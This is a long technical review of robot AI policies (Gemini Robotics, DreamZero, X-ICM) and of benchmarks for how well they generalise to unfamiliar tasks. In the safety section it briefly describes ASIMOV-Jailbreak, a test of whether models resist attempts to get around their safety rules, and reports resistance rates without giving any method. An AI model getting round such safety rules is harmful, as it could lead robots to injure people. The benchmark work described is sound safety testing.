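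The 200 tasks are evidence that one policy can do many different things. They would be evidence of generalisation only if the policy had never trained on them, and the published improvements don't separate trained tasks from untrained ones. Tying a bow is delicate enough that the developers probably collected demonstrations of it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* says the previous model could complete tasks "even if it hasn't been trained on them before", but it also gives no figures. π0.7's developers reported success on new tasks and robots separately from familiar ones, so their results are more useful for judging generalisation.

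In the factory trial, Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz put Apollo 2 to work on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot did kitting, which means gathering the parts that workers will need further down the line. It took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line required and put each one in the right container. ER tracked the overall workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Together they achieved the 96% success rate.

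The robot had trained for this job. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that a few weeks of further training improved the model considerably, and that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line. The small drop is encouraging, since SayCan's execution success fell by 14 points between a mock kitchen and a real one. However, the move changed the robot's location but not its task.

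The trial was a proof of concept, and its 96% success rate is hard to judge. 凤凰网科技 notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 80% to 99%. With 480 successes in 500 attempts, the range would be 94% to 97%.

It is unclear from the published 96% success rate whether an attempt means one bracket or a complete kit, or whether a robot that dropped a bracket and picked it up again counted as successful. If the rate is for single brackets and errors are independent, a kit of ten brackets would be entirely correct only about 66% of the time. Apptronik's *Kitting* points out that mistakes in a kit can disrupt later assembly and lead to costly rework, so a factory would care more about the success rate for complete kits.

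Kitting requires some flexibility. If the order of parts changes from car to car, the planner has to direct the same grasping skill to different brackets in turn. This usefully separates the skill from its target, but only within a small set of parts that the developers chose in advance.

### Declining dangerous instructions

A robot that follows instructions well will also follow harmful ones unless something stops it. Google DeepMind tests its models' judgment with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV.

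The version in *Gemini Robotics* uses questions about situations. In one example, someone tells a robot working as a chef to pour boiling liquid into a trash bin, and the model has to say whether the instruction is undesirable. The model answers yes, because the liquid could damage the bin, make a mess and hurt someone. This tests whether a model recognises danger when asked, but a robot in a kitchen would have to notice the danger unprompted and refuse to move.

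ASIMOV-2.0 adds videos and questions about the limits of the robot's body. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues describe tests of common-sense facts, such as that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. In a harder test, a model is told that its gripper is a simple clamp that can't hold unbalanced objects, and must point to a safe place to grasp an object. When models had to combine an image, physics and the limits of a body, every model violated at least 30% of the constraints. The researchers tested the leading models of September 2025, including GPT-5, so newer ones may do better. The models also tended to score lower on images and video than on text, which is a problem for robots that rely on cameras.

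ASIMOV-Agentic, released with Gemini Robotics 2, tests whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls involving the VLA and whether it asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Parada calls ER 2 the company's safest robotics model so far at obeying safety constraints and detecting people nearby. The models are designed to stop work when someone enters the robot's operating area, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". ASIMOV-Jailbreak, added in November 2026, tests whether a model resists attempts to get around its safety rules. The general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of these attempts, compared with 82% for ER 2.

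These results come from models that answer questions or direct other models, so they don't show what the VLA would do if given a dangerous instruction directly. The first VLA inherited Gemini's safety training, but that training covers harmful conversation, such as hate speech and bad medical advice. Pouring hot liquid into a cup and pouring it over someone's hand require much the same skill, and this design relies mainly on the planner to tell them apart.

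The team also says that a VLA needs to work with conventional safety controllers, which prevent collisions and limit how hard a robot pushes. Those controllers can't detect that a robot is serving peanuts to someone who is allergic to them.

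## DreamZero: choosing movements by predicting video

DreamZero is a robot policy that Nvidia published in February 2026. It predicts the next second or two of video from the robot's cameras, together with the movements that would produce what the video shows. Its developers call this kind of policy a world-action model because it predicts both how the scene will change and what the robot should do.

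*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) points out that a VLA fails at "untie the shoelace" if its robot data lacks that skill. Still pictures and text can teach a VLA what a shoelace is but not how a bow comes undone. Web video shows that movement, along with ironing, painting and many other tasks that nobody has demonstrated on a robot. DreamZero is based on the hypothesis that a model that can generate a believable clip of a robot untying a shoe already contains much of what the robot needs to perform the task.

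### Predicting frames and movements together

DreamZero starts from Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Wan2.1 takes a picture and a sentence and produces a clip that continues from the picture. The developers added small components that convert joint positions and movements into the model's internal format, then trained the model further on robot recordings.

Let o be the camera images so far, l the instruction, q the positions of the joints, v the future frames and a the movements. Ye and colleagues split the prediction into two factors:

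$$p(v, a \mid o, l, q) = p(v \mid o, l, q)\; p(a \mid o, v, q)$$

The first factor is video prediction, and the second is inverse dynamics, which means working out the movements that would turn the present scene into the predicted one. The instruction appears only in the video factor. If the frames already show two grippers pulling the loops apart, the instruction adds no information about how to move the joints.

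A robot could therefore learn inverse dynamics from recordings of itself doing any chore, then reuse it for a chore it has no recordings of. In principle, this separates how to move from what to do more cleanly than a VLA does. But the separation is an assumption, because one network handles both video prediction and inverse dynamics, and it receives the instruction throughout.

DreamZero works in chunks of 1.6 seconds, each containing eight frames of video and 48 movements on its main test robot. It uses flow matching, as π0.5 does, but generates the frames and the movements together. While the robot moves, the software replaces the predicted frames with real camera images, so errors in the video don't build up from one chunk to the next.

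Generating video is slow. A simple version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to produce each 1.6-second chunk. The team cut this to 150 milliseconds, or about seven chunks a second, on two of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Much of the gain came from ordinary engineering, such as splitting the work between chips and using less precise arithmetic. The software also cuts the noise-removal steps from 16 to four by reusing a step's result when the direction has barely changed. The robot keeps moving while the model computes the next chunk.

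The DreamZero-Flash variant needs only one denoising step. After one step, the predicted frames are still rough, but the movements must be final. Limiting ordinary DreamZero to one step cut its progress at clearing a table from 83% to 52%. DreamZero-Flash is trained to predict clean movements from very noisy frames, and it reached 74% with one step, which suggests that the robot can act on quite a blurry prediction of the future.

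### Untying, ironing and shaking hands

The developers recorded about 500 hours on the AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms, in 22 places including homes, shops and restaurants. They retired each task after 50 episodes, so operators had to keep inventing new ones. They trained two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's own GR00T N1.6, on the same recordings. One version of each VLA started from a plain VLM, and the other had already been trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. A second set of tests used a single-armed Franka robot and policies trained on DROID.

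| Test | Trials per policy | DreamZero's progress | Progress of VLAs with earlier robot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks | 80 | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, unseen tasks | 80 | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, unseen verbs | 40 | 49% | 31% (GR00T N1.6), 33% (π0.5) |

All the AgiBot tests used unfamiliar surroundings and objects, and the VLAs without earlier robot training scored close to zero. The paper's headline claim of a twofold improvement fits the AgiBot results, but DreamZero's improvement on the Franka robot was about 1.5-fold. The Franka fully completed 9 of its 40 unseen trials with DreamZero, 5 with GR00T and 3 with π0.5, and differences of that size could be due to chance.

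Of the six kinds of new instruction, these tests cover new scenes, new objects and some new movements. Ye and colleagues count a task as unseen if its combination of motion and type of object is missing from the data, so folding socks is unseen for a robot that has folded only shirts. Several of the ten AgiBot tasks are new only in this sense. The robot stacked cubes after training on stacking bowls, and folded a map after training on clothes. Removing a hat from a mannequin is mostly grasping and lifting, and it had the highest score the researchers highlight (85.7%). Untying a shoelace and shaking hands (59.2%) are much closer to new movements.

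The instructions also gave the robot a lot of help. The shoelace prompt specified using both arms to "simultaneously grasp the two loops" and then moving them in opposite directions. This is closer to coaching π0.7 through using an air fryer than to saying "untie my shoe". None of the instructions required the robot to go against a habit in its training data.

Some of the VLAs' partial credit came from reaching for an object and trying to grasp it, which they often did whatever the instruction said. The training data also suited them badly, since a developer who wanted a good VLA would collect more repetitive data, or far more data. The team also built VLAs about as large as DreamZero, without earlier robot training, and these made no progress even on easy pick-and-place tasks. After the team trained the policies on 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations of one chore, DreamZero was clearly better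 at packing fruit but only about level with the best VLAs at folding shirts and clearing tables. The results are good evidence that a world-action model learns more from varied recordings than a VLA does, but weaker evidence that it beats a VLA trained the way its developers would choose.

Most of DreamZero's failures began in the predicted video. When asked to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard, the model generated a video of the robot passing the marker from one hand to the other, and the robot did exactly that. Another robot followed a predicted video in which it picked up bread before opening the oven, and got stuck. In *JEPA-WAM*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suspect that world-action models also take the scene shortcut.

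### Learning from 12 minutes of human video

If video prediction supplies the plan, footage of a person or another robot doing a task should help even when it contains no record of robot movements. Ye and colleagues tested this on nine of the ten unseen AgiBot tasks. For each task, they recorded eight examples by people (12 minutes across all tasks) and eight by YAM, another two-armed robot (20 minutes). DreamZero then trained on these clips mixed with its original data, using the clips only for video prediction.

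Progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with the human video and to 55.4% with the robot video. These gains are promising but uncertain. The 16-point gain from the human video has a standard error of about 13 points if the two results are independent. The baseline was the original model, not one trained for the same extra time without the new clips. The clips also showed the test tasks themselves, so those tasks were no longer new to the video half of the model.

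*Zero-WAM* (2026) provides some independent support. Its model was trained on robot data and paired human and robot examples. It was then tested in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, on seven tasks that were not in its robot demonstrations. It beat both comparison models on all seven, with large gains at opening a microwave and stamping a seal.

Ye and colleagues also adapted DreamZero to the YAM robot using 30 minutes of recordings from 11 tasks. They report that it could then handle pumpkins, teddy bears and other objects that weren't in those recordings, though they give examples rather than success rates.

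### Whether the robot needs to predict video at all

Predicting video might help by giving the robot a plan to follow, or it might help only during training, after which the robot no longer needs it. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) treats these as separate designs, along with policies that use a video model's internal features without generating a full clip.

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two benefits in *Fast-WAM*. Their policy combines a video model of 5 billion parameters with an action expert of 1 billion. During training, the policy learns to predict both future frames and movements, but the action expert cannot use the future frames, so the software can skip generating them at run time. The policy passes the current image through the video model once and produces its movements in 190 milliseconds, compared with 810 for a version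 that generates the frames first.

Skipping the frames made little difference in their tests. On RoboTwin, Fast-WAM succeeded in 91.8% of trials, and the version that generated frames first succeeded in 91.3%. Removing video prediction from training lowered success to 83.8% on RoboTwin and to 10% on a real robot folding towels. Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may help mainly during training.

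But Fast-WAM's tasks came from its training data, whereas the case for DreamZero rests on unfamiliar tasks. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs in unfamiliar surroundings, using the same video model and action experts of the same size. The table shows these results beside the earlier ones.

| Test | Conditions | Generates frames first | Skips the frames |
|---|---|---|---|
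| RoboTwin (Yuan and colleagues) | Familiar tasks | 91.3% | 91.8% |
| LIBERO, a simulated benchmark (Yuan and colleagues) | Familiar tasks | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| Simulation, after training on DROID (Kapoor and colleagues) | New surroundings | 96.7% | 9.2% |
| Real robot, after training on DROID (Kapoor and colleagues) | New surroundings | 80.0% | 13.3% |

With 120 simulated and 60 real trials per policy, these gaps are far too large to be chance. Fast-WAM often handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or gave up on the right object after missing a grasp. The video model could still generate sensible clips of the same rooms, so skipping the frames seems to have kept the robot from using what the video model had learned. The tasks were ordinary, such as putting blocks in a bowl, so these results don't show how the policies handle new movements, only new scenes.

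Kapoor and colleagues also found a way to get most of the benefit without generating the frames. A video generator turns noise into a clip, and running it backwards turns a clip into the noise that would have produced it. In training, they run the generator backwards on the clip of what happened next in each demonstration, take one large step forwards from the resulting noise, and train the action expert on the video model's internal values at that point. On the robot, the software starts from new random noise and takes a single step. This method succeeded in 93.3% of simulated trials, and a faster version succeeded in 85.0% of real ones with about a sixth of the delay of generating frames first.

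The link to the real future was essential. When the researchers trained with unrelated noise, the internal values could correspond to one future and the demonstrated movements to another, and success in the DROID simulation fell below 3%. So a robot in an unfamiliar room seems to need to commit to one particular future, even without a finished picture of it.

### When the video looks right and the movement fails

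A model can generate a believable video of a task and still produce movements that fail. *EVO-WAM* (2026) describes a model that had to place a blue stapler on a scale. The generated video showed the stapler ending up on the scale, but when a simulator ran the movements generated with that video, the gripper failed to grasp the stapler and it stayed on the table. *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) traces some failures of this kind to the part of the model that produces movements, which can respond to irrelevant areas of the image instead of the place where the gripper meets the object.

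In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often the generated video causes the failure. They trained a separate inverse-dynamics model on 9,637 hours of robot data and kept it fixed. Given real footage of LIBERO tasks it had not trained on, the model recovered movements that succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 72.3% for replaying the original movements. Given footage generated by two video models that had trained on other tasks, it succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. The errors in the generated footage were concentrated around the gripper and its contact with objects, where a small mistake can make the robot fail but hardly matters to a person watching the video.

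This is a serious problem for the idea that web video can supply missing movements, but it doesn't refute DreamZero. Those video models were trained on simulated benchmarks with far less variety than DreamZero's 500 hours of training data, and a separate model inferred the movements from finished images. Much of the problem also seems fixable. When Zhao and colleagues penalised the video models for frames that implied the wrong movement, success on unseen tasks and in changed surroundings rose from near zero to as much as 47.0%.

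### Other groups' results in late 2026

Later comparisons with VLAs are mixed. In the DROID simulation, Kapoor and colleagues' frame-generating policy succeeded in 96.7% of trials and π0.5 in 65.0%, which supports Ye and colleagues' claim about unfamiliar surroundings. In contrast, *OpenWAM* (2026) reports that across several simulated benchmarks, world-action models did better under familiar conditions and VLAs did better under unfamiliar ones.

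A table in *Faster-WAM* (2026) gives an idea of where world-action models struggle. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters familiar simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 85.7% of trials overall and LingBot-VA, a world-action model, in 69.5%. They did about equally well when instructions were reworded (85.6% and 86.4%). The largest gap was on changed backgrounds, where π0.5 scored 94.6% and LingBot-VA, despite learning from so much video, scored 53.1%.

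*OpenWAM* concludes that enough varied training data can make up for the weakness of either design. Varied data also helped in Ye and colleagues' own tests, where DreamZero's progress on easy tasks rose from 33% to 50% when it trained on varied recordings instead of the same number of hours of repetitive ones. The choice between a video model and a VLM may therefore matter less than DreamZero's first results suggested.

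None of these studies repeats DreamZero's test on the ten unseen tasks. *Agentic World Action Models* (2026) comes closest. It reruns the published model on RoboTwin and eight real tasks, but the researchers first trained the model on demonstrations of each real task. The real-task results therefore measure how well DreamZero learns a task from demonstrations, not whether it can do a task it hasn't been shown, such as ironing a shirt.

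## INT-ACT, AGNOSTOS and RoboArena: shared tests on unfamiliar tasks

π0.7 and DreamZero were tested by their own developers, who chose the tasks, ran the trials and set up the rival models for comparison. This can make a policy look better than it is, even if no one cheats. Developers know roughly what their training data contains, usually tune their own model more carefully than anyone else's, and have little reason to publish a task that every model failed. A shared test gives policies from different groups the same tasks, and usually someone other than the developers runs the trials.

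INT-ACT, AGNOSTOS and RoboArena, which all appeared in 2025, test robot policies on unfamiliar tasks. The first two run in simulation, so anyone can repeat them under the same conditions, but a simulator only approximates how real objects slip and bend. RoboArena uses real robots in several laboratories, where trials can't be repeated exactly.

### INT-ACT: reaching for the right object

The carrot-and-plate rewordings in the first section came from INT-ACT, a set of simulated tasks. Fang and colleagues started with SimplerEnv, a simulator that produces policy rankings similar to those from real robots, and expanded its four tasks for the Bridge robot to 50. They made three kinds of changes.

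| Family | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | An unfamiliar object to move, an unfamiliar destination, both, or a new pairing of familiar objects | Putting a carrot on a sponge |
| Language | The verb, an added "not", or a description in place of a name | "put the orange object on the yellow object" |
| Scene and reasoning | Extra objects, a riddle, or both | The riddle about the rabbit's favourite vegetable, with a toy rabbit and an eggplant on the table |

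The researchers ran 72 episodes per task and scored each one on whether the gripper came close to the object it should move (which they call intention), whether it grasped that object, and whether it finished the task. They tested two versions of π0. One started from Physical Intelligence's released model, and the other started from PaliGemma, the VLM that π0 is built on, and was trained on no robot data except Bridge. They also tested SpatialVLA, Magma (a VLA trained on both web and robot data) and two sizes of Octo, an older design that doesn't start from a VLM.

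| Policy | All tasks: approached | All tasks: grasped | All tasks: finished | Original four: approached | Original four: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, from PaliGemma | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% | 100% | 68.1% |
| π0, from the released model | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% | 99.0% | 47.6% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% | 96.5% | 29.2% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% | 100% | 39.6% |
| Octo Base | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% | 74.7% | 8.3% |
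| Octo Small | 31.5% | 13.9% | 1.6% | 56.6% | 5.2% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that a VLM helps a policy work out what to do in unfamiliar situations, but that the policy can't reliably carry it out. The gap between approaching the right object and finishing the task is large, though it is almost as large on the four original tasks, where the released π0 approached the right object 99% of the time and finished less than half the time. For Magma and SpatialVLA, the gap was wider on the original tasks than across the whole suite. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from clumsiness that has little to do with unfamiliarity.

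The high approach scores are also weaker evidence of understanding than they look, because SimplerEnv's original scenes contain only the object to move and its destination. If the table holds only a carrot and a plate, a policy that ignores the instruction will probably still reach for the carrot, which is another case of the scene shortcut.

When the instruction was a riddle, the four VLAs approached the right object in 87% to 94% of trials in uncluttered scenes, but in only 39% to 56% when the scene also contained misleading objects. Clutter alone doesn't explain the drop, because the released π0 still managed 83% with extra objects and a plain instruction. In the carrot version, the policies rarely attempted to pick up wrong objects unless the riddle and the toy rabbit appeared together. The most likely explanation is that the policies had never solved the riddle, and could choose the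 right object without solving it when the rabbit was absent. An orange placed next to a carton of orange juice also confused all four.

When the researchers changed only where an object had to go, the grasping rate sometimes varied by as much as 40%. Picking up a carrot should be the same movement whether it is going onto a plate or a keyboard. But the keyboard also changes the camera image, so we can't tell from this test whether the new purpose or the new image affected the grasp.

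### What robot training does to language

When Fang and colleagues questioned PaliGemma before any robot training, it showed considerable understanding of the INT-ACT scenes and instructions. The policies built from such models were much more fragile. The table gives the share of trials completed before and after each change of wording. The figures in brackets are the share of trials in which the gripper approached the right object.

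| Policy | New verb | Description instead of a name | Added "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, from PaliGemma | 68% → 58% (100% → 99%) | 80% → 62% (100% → 99%) | 63% → 39% (91% → 80%) |
| π0, from the released model | 48% → 39% (99% → 89%) | 60% → 43% (99% → 96%) | 47% → 22% (96% → 72%) |
| Magma | 29% → 27% (97% → 91%) | 35% → 25% (98% → 92%) | 28% → 14% (97% → 79%) |
| SpatialVLA | 40% → 29% (100% → 52%) | 44% → 40% (100% → 71%) | 23% → 23% (100% → 72%) |

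The researchers also trained a version of the released π0 on paraphrased instructions. With new verbs, it approached the right object in 98.6% of trials, as often as before, but its success rate still fell from 57% to 45%. When instructions described objects by their appearance, the model succeeded in 41% of trials, slightly less often than the version trained without paraphrases.

The robot finishes the job less often when the instruction is worded unusually, even though the scene and the required movement are the same and the gripper goes to the same carrot. If the sentence only selected which skill to use, an odd phrasing might select the wrong skill, but it shouldn't make the robot worse at performing the right one. In these policies, the wording seems to affect how well the robot moves.

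Fang and colleagues blame end-to-end robot training for eroding the VLM's abilities. That is plausible, and Magma's success rate fell only slightly with new verbs, which fits the idea that web data helps preserve those abilities, although Magma also started from a lower rate. But answering questions about a picture and moving an arm are different tests, so the comparison with PaliGemma doesn't measure how much the model forgot. The knowledge could still be in the network without reaching the part that produces movements.

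### AGNOSTOS: 23 tasks without demonstrations

INT-ACT's tasks are mostly variations on putting one thing on another. *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduces AGNOSTOS, a benchmark in the RLBench simulator that is meant to cover different kinds of tasks. Policies can train on 200 demonstrations of each of 18 tasks, and are then tested on 23 others they have never trained on.

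The 23 tasks come in two levels of difficulty. Thirteen share a type of object, such as cups, or a type of motion, such as stacking, with the training tasks. The other ten share neither, so they are closer to what this report calls new movements. The researchers ran 75 episodes of each task. They used the same 3,600 demonstrations to fine-tune the models that had been trained on other robots' data.

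| Model | What it builds on | 13 partly familiar tasks | 10 unfamiliar tasks | All 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct | The 18 training tasks only | 19.0% | 7.6% | 14.0% |
| RDT | Large robot datasets | 10.4% | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| OpenVLA | A VLM and large robot datasets | 16.9% | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| π0 | A VLM and large robot datasets | 21.7% | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| VoxPoser | Existing language and vision models | 18.1% | 12.1% | 15.6% |
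| X-ICM, 7 billion parameters | An LLM and the 18 training tasks | 28.6% | 16.9% | 23.5% |
| X-ICM, 72 billion parameters | An LLM and the 18 training tasks | 37.6% | 20.3% | 30.1% |

PerAct has no web-trained VLM, and its robot data came only from the 18 tasks, yet it did about as well as OpenVLA. What OpenVLA had learned from the web and from other robots helped it little on these tasks.

The scores on the ten unfamiliar tasks are low, but they still overstate how well the policies handle such tasks, because one task, with a USB stick, was easy for nearly every policy. π0 succeeded at it 97% of the time but averaged 2.5% on the other nine. Across all 23 tasks, there were seven at which π0 never succeeded.

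The test is weaker evidence of what π0 could do before fine-tuning. Training a general model on 18 simulated tasks may make it lose some of its earlier abilities, much as robot training seems to weaken a VLM's language skills. But testing π0 without any fine-tuning would also be unfair, because it would have to control an unfamiliar simulated arm.

### How X-ICM borrows from other tasks

Zhou and colleagues propose X-ICM as a remedy. It uses an ordinary LLM to write the robot's movements through in-context learning, in which the LLM picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters.

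The method turns each demonstration into text. It divides the workspace into a grid with 100 positions in each direction and lists where the objects are, as in "block: [52, 50, 19]". It then lists the key moments, when the gripper opens or closes or the arm almost stops. It describes each moment with seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for whether the gripper is open. The prompt contains 18 demonstrations, followed by the new instruction and the positions of the new objects. The LLM continues the pattern by writing the key poses for the new task, and the arm moves through them.

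The choice of examples matters, since a demonstration of stacking cups is of little help with a lamp. Zhou and colleagues train an image generator to predict how a scene will look at the end of a task, given the first image and the instruction. They take the generator's internal values as a description f of what the task changes. For the new task u and each demonstration i, they compute

$$R_i = \frac{f^{u} \cdot f_i}{\lVert f^{u} \rVert \, \lVert f_i \rVert}$$

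which is 1 when the two descriptions point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The 18 demonstrations with the highest scores go into the prompt. With random demonstrations instead, the larger model's success rate fell from 30.1% to 25.2%, so most of the method's ability doesn't depend on choosing well. The LLM matters more. Among five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, success ranged from 9.5% to 23.5%.

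The smaller X-ICM model beat π0 by 6 percentage points, and the larger one beat it by 12.6. The larger model also succeeded at least occasionally on every task. This is impressive for an LLM with no robot training, but the comparison favours X-ICM because in simulation it received the exact positions of the objects, while π0 worked from images. VoxPoser also received exact positions, so the smaller model's lead of 7.9 points over VoxPoser is the fairer measure. Zhou and colleagues designed both the benchmark and X-ICM, which came first on it.

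On a real robot arm, X-ICM had to find the objects with a camera. The researchers asked it to clear a table by stacking cups, putting the stack on a plate and placing a mango on top, with no demonstrations of those steps. In 20 attempts, it stacked the cups eight times, got them onto the plate five times and completed the whole task once.

### RoboArena: blind comparisons on real robots

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators choose their own tasks instead of using a fixed set. The evaluators worked at seven academic institutions, all with the same type of Franka arm. A central server first assigned an evaluator two policies without revealing which ones. The evaluator then arranged any scene they liked, wrote an instruction and ran both policies. They scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, said which policy was better and explained why.

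A statistical model turns these preferences into a ranking. The standard one, called Bradley-Terry, gives each policy a strength θ:

$$p(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two equally strong policies each win half the time, and a policy with a lead of 1 wins about 73% of the time. But this assumes that every comparison happens under the same conditions, whereas one RoboArena evaluator might ask for a cup and the next for a folded towel. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that tasks fall into hidden groups of different difficulty, and they model a win for A as A succeeding where B fails:

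$$p(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_{t} \nu_t\; \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\bigr)$$

Here ν is the share of comparisons in group t, τ is the group's difficulty, and ψ adjusts for a policy being unusually good or bad at that group. Software estimates all three from the preferences alone.

If policy A succeeds at 60% of tasks in a group of medium difficulty and policy B at 40%, A alone succeeds in 36% of comparisons and B alone in 16%. If the difficulty τ rises by 3, their success rates drop to about 7% and 3%, and both fail in nearly every comparison. A tie on a very hard task is therefore poor evidence that two policies are equally good, which the model accounts for.

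To check the method, the evaluators also ran the other five policies in the pool on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials over 612 comparisons. The ranking from blind pairs matched this exhaustive ranking much better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and it came close to it after about 100 comparisons. However, the check favored the blind pairs because they used the same tasks and evaluators as the exhaustive ranking.

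In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores, often because one robot moved more decisively than another that made equal progress. A high rank therefore partly reflects how well a robot moves.

### What the evaluators saw

All seven policies in the 2025 pool were built on PaliGemma or π0. They performed well across different rooms, lighting and camera angles. They were most reliable at moving objects and worst at using tools, handling cloth and following instructions that depended on detail.

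Atreya and colleagues had an LLM summarise the evaluators' notes on each policy. The strongest policy, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, could put a blue cup into a yellow bowl and handle an instruction with a typo. It moved even when told to do absolutely nothing, and when asked to place a carrot and then fold a towel, it never folded the towel. In another comparison, the evaluator asked two policies to push a cup, and both picked it up.

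The last example and the request to do nothing both conflict with what robots usually do in demonstrations, which are full of grasping and almost never show a robot keeping still. These are only anecdotes, however. RoboArena's evaluators change the room, the objects and the instruction all at once, and Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to study one factor at a time. There is no success rate for the more usual "pick up" instruction, with the same cup in the same place, to compare with the instruction to push it.

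The way a policy generates movements can apparently affect how well it follows instructions. Policies that produced movements as compressed tokens followed language more precisely than those that used flow matching, including when both started from the same model and learned from the same DROID recordings.

### Standings in 2026

RoboArena continued as a public leaderboard. In early June, Feng (2026) reported in *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* that the start-up Spirit AI said its model was the first Chinese model to top the leaderboard. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* also describes Spirit's model as competing for the top spot, but with a score based on few comparisons. DreamZero and other world-action models also ranked high.

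By then, the leaderboard was important enough for people to game it. In *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, Pertsch (2026) announced on behalf of the maintainers that they had seen some evidence of manipulation and had taken steps to protect the results. According to the blog post, some teams volunteered to assess policies but often didn't complete the evaluations they were assigned. Blind testing doesn't prevent this, because an evaluator who recognises a favoured policy can still raise its rank by abandoning comparisons it is losing. The leaderboard now marks models with few comparisons.

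The models in the 2025 tests are now old. In early December 2026, on NVIDIA's leaderboard for its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, π0 succeeded in 5.0% of trials, DreamZero in 25.7%, π0.5 in 28.0% and the leader, AMP1, in 86.0%. AMP1 is an agent built on a language model, which makes it more like X-ICM than a VLA. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines several benchmarks, also ranks language models first and second. Nine of its top ten systems were less than three months old in late November.

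The low scores on INT-ACT and AGNOSTOS are good evidence about how π0 and its contemporaries generalised, but today's systems may generalise better. Models can still be better at choosing an action than at carrying it out. In a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other general models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. All four trailed a specialised policy at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it once the prompt mentioned the handles.

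### General ability and learning from demonstrations

The largest recent test on real robots is *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project with a similar name. It used RoboArena's blind pairs but hired full-time operators instead of relying on volunteers from competing teams. The test included 5,699 comparisons made in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. It covered five VLAs, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 on four types of robot.

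None of the eight succeeded more than 13% of the time in any task category. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. These rates are much lower than RoboLab's best score, partly because the evaluators could ask for anything they considered feasible. In the 901 comparisons between a general model and a VLA, the general model got further in 394, the VLA got further in 265, and 242 were ties. Opus 5.5 and Astra led their VLA opponents by an average of 11 to 12 points of progress, while Grok trailed its opponents by 7.5.

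The same project fine-tuned the VLAs on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 set tasks, recorded on the robot and at the site used for testing. π0.5 then succeeded in 84% of trials on the Franka arm and 93.6% on a two-armed robot. Success after fine-tuning was a poor predictor of how well a policy handled new requests. MolmoAct2 had the best relative score of the five VLAs in every category of the open-ended test, but after fine-tuning it succeeded in only 54% of trials on the Franka arm, 30 points behind π0.5.

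## Experiments that change the instruction and keep the scene

An instruction-swap test keeps the scene the same and changes only the instruction, to another one that is feasible there. Suppose a robot has been putting a bottle of ketchup in a basket, with a carton of milk nearby. If someone then asks for the milk, a robot that follows the instruction will pick it up, while one that takes its task from the scene will pick up the ketchup again. RoboArena's results can't show how much the words contribute, because its evaluators changed the room, the objects and the instruction together.

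Most tests of this kind use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a Franka arm. Researchers report LIBERO scores for nearly every new VLA. Scores above 90% are common, but on some tasks a policy can reach that level without using the instructions.

### The LIBERO suites

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 130 tasks for studying how a robot learns one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations. VLA developers mostly use 40 of the tasks, grouped into four suites of ten.

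In the Object suite, every instruction has the form "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", with a different object each time. In the Spatial suite, the robot must put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and the instruction identifies the bowl by its location. The ten Goal tasks use the same objects in the same places but have different goals, such as turning on the stove or pushing a plate to the front of it. The Long suite has tasks with several steps.

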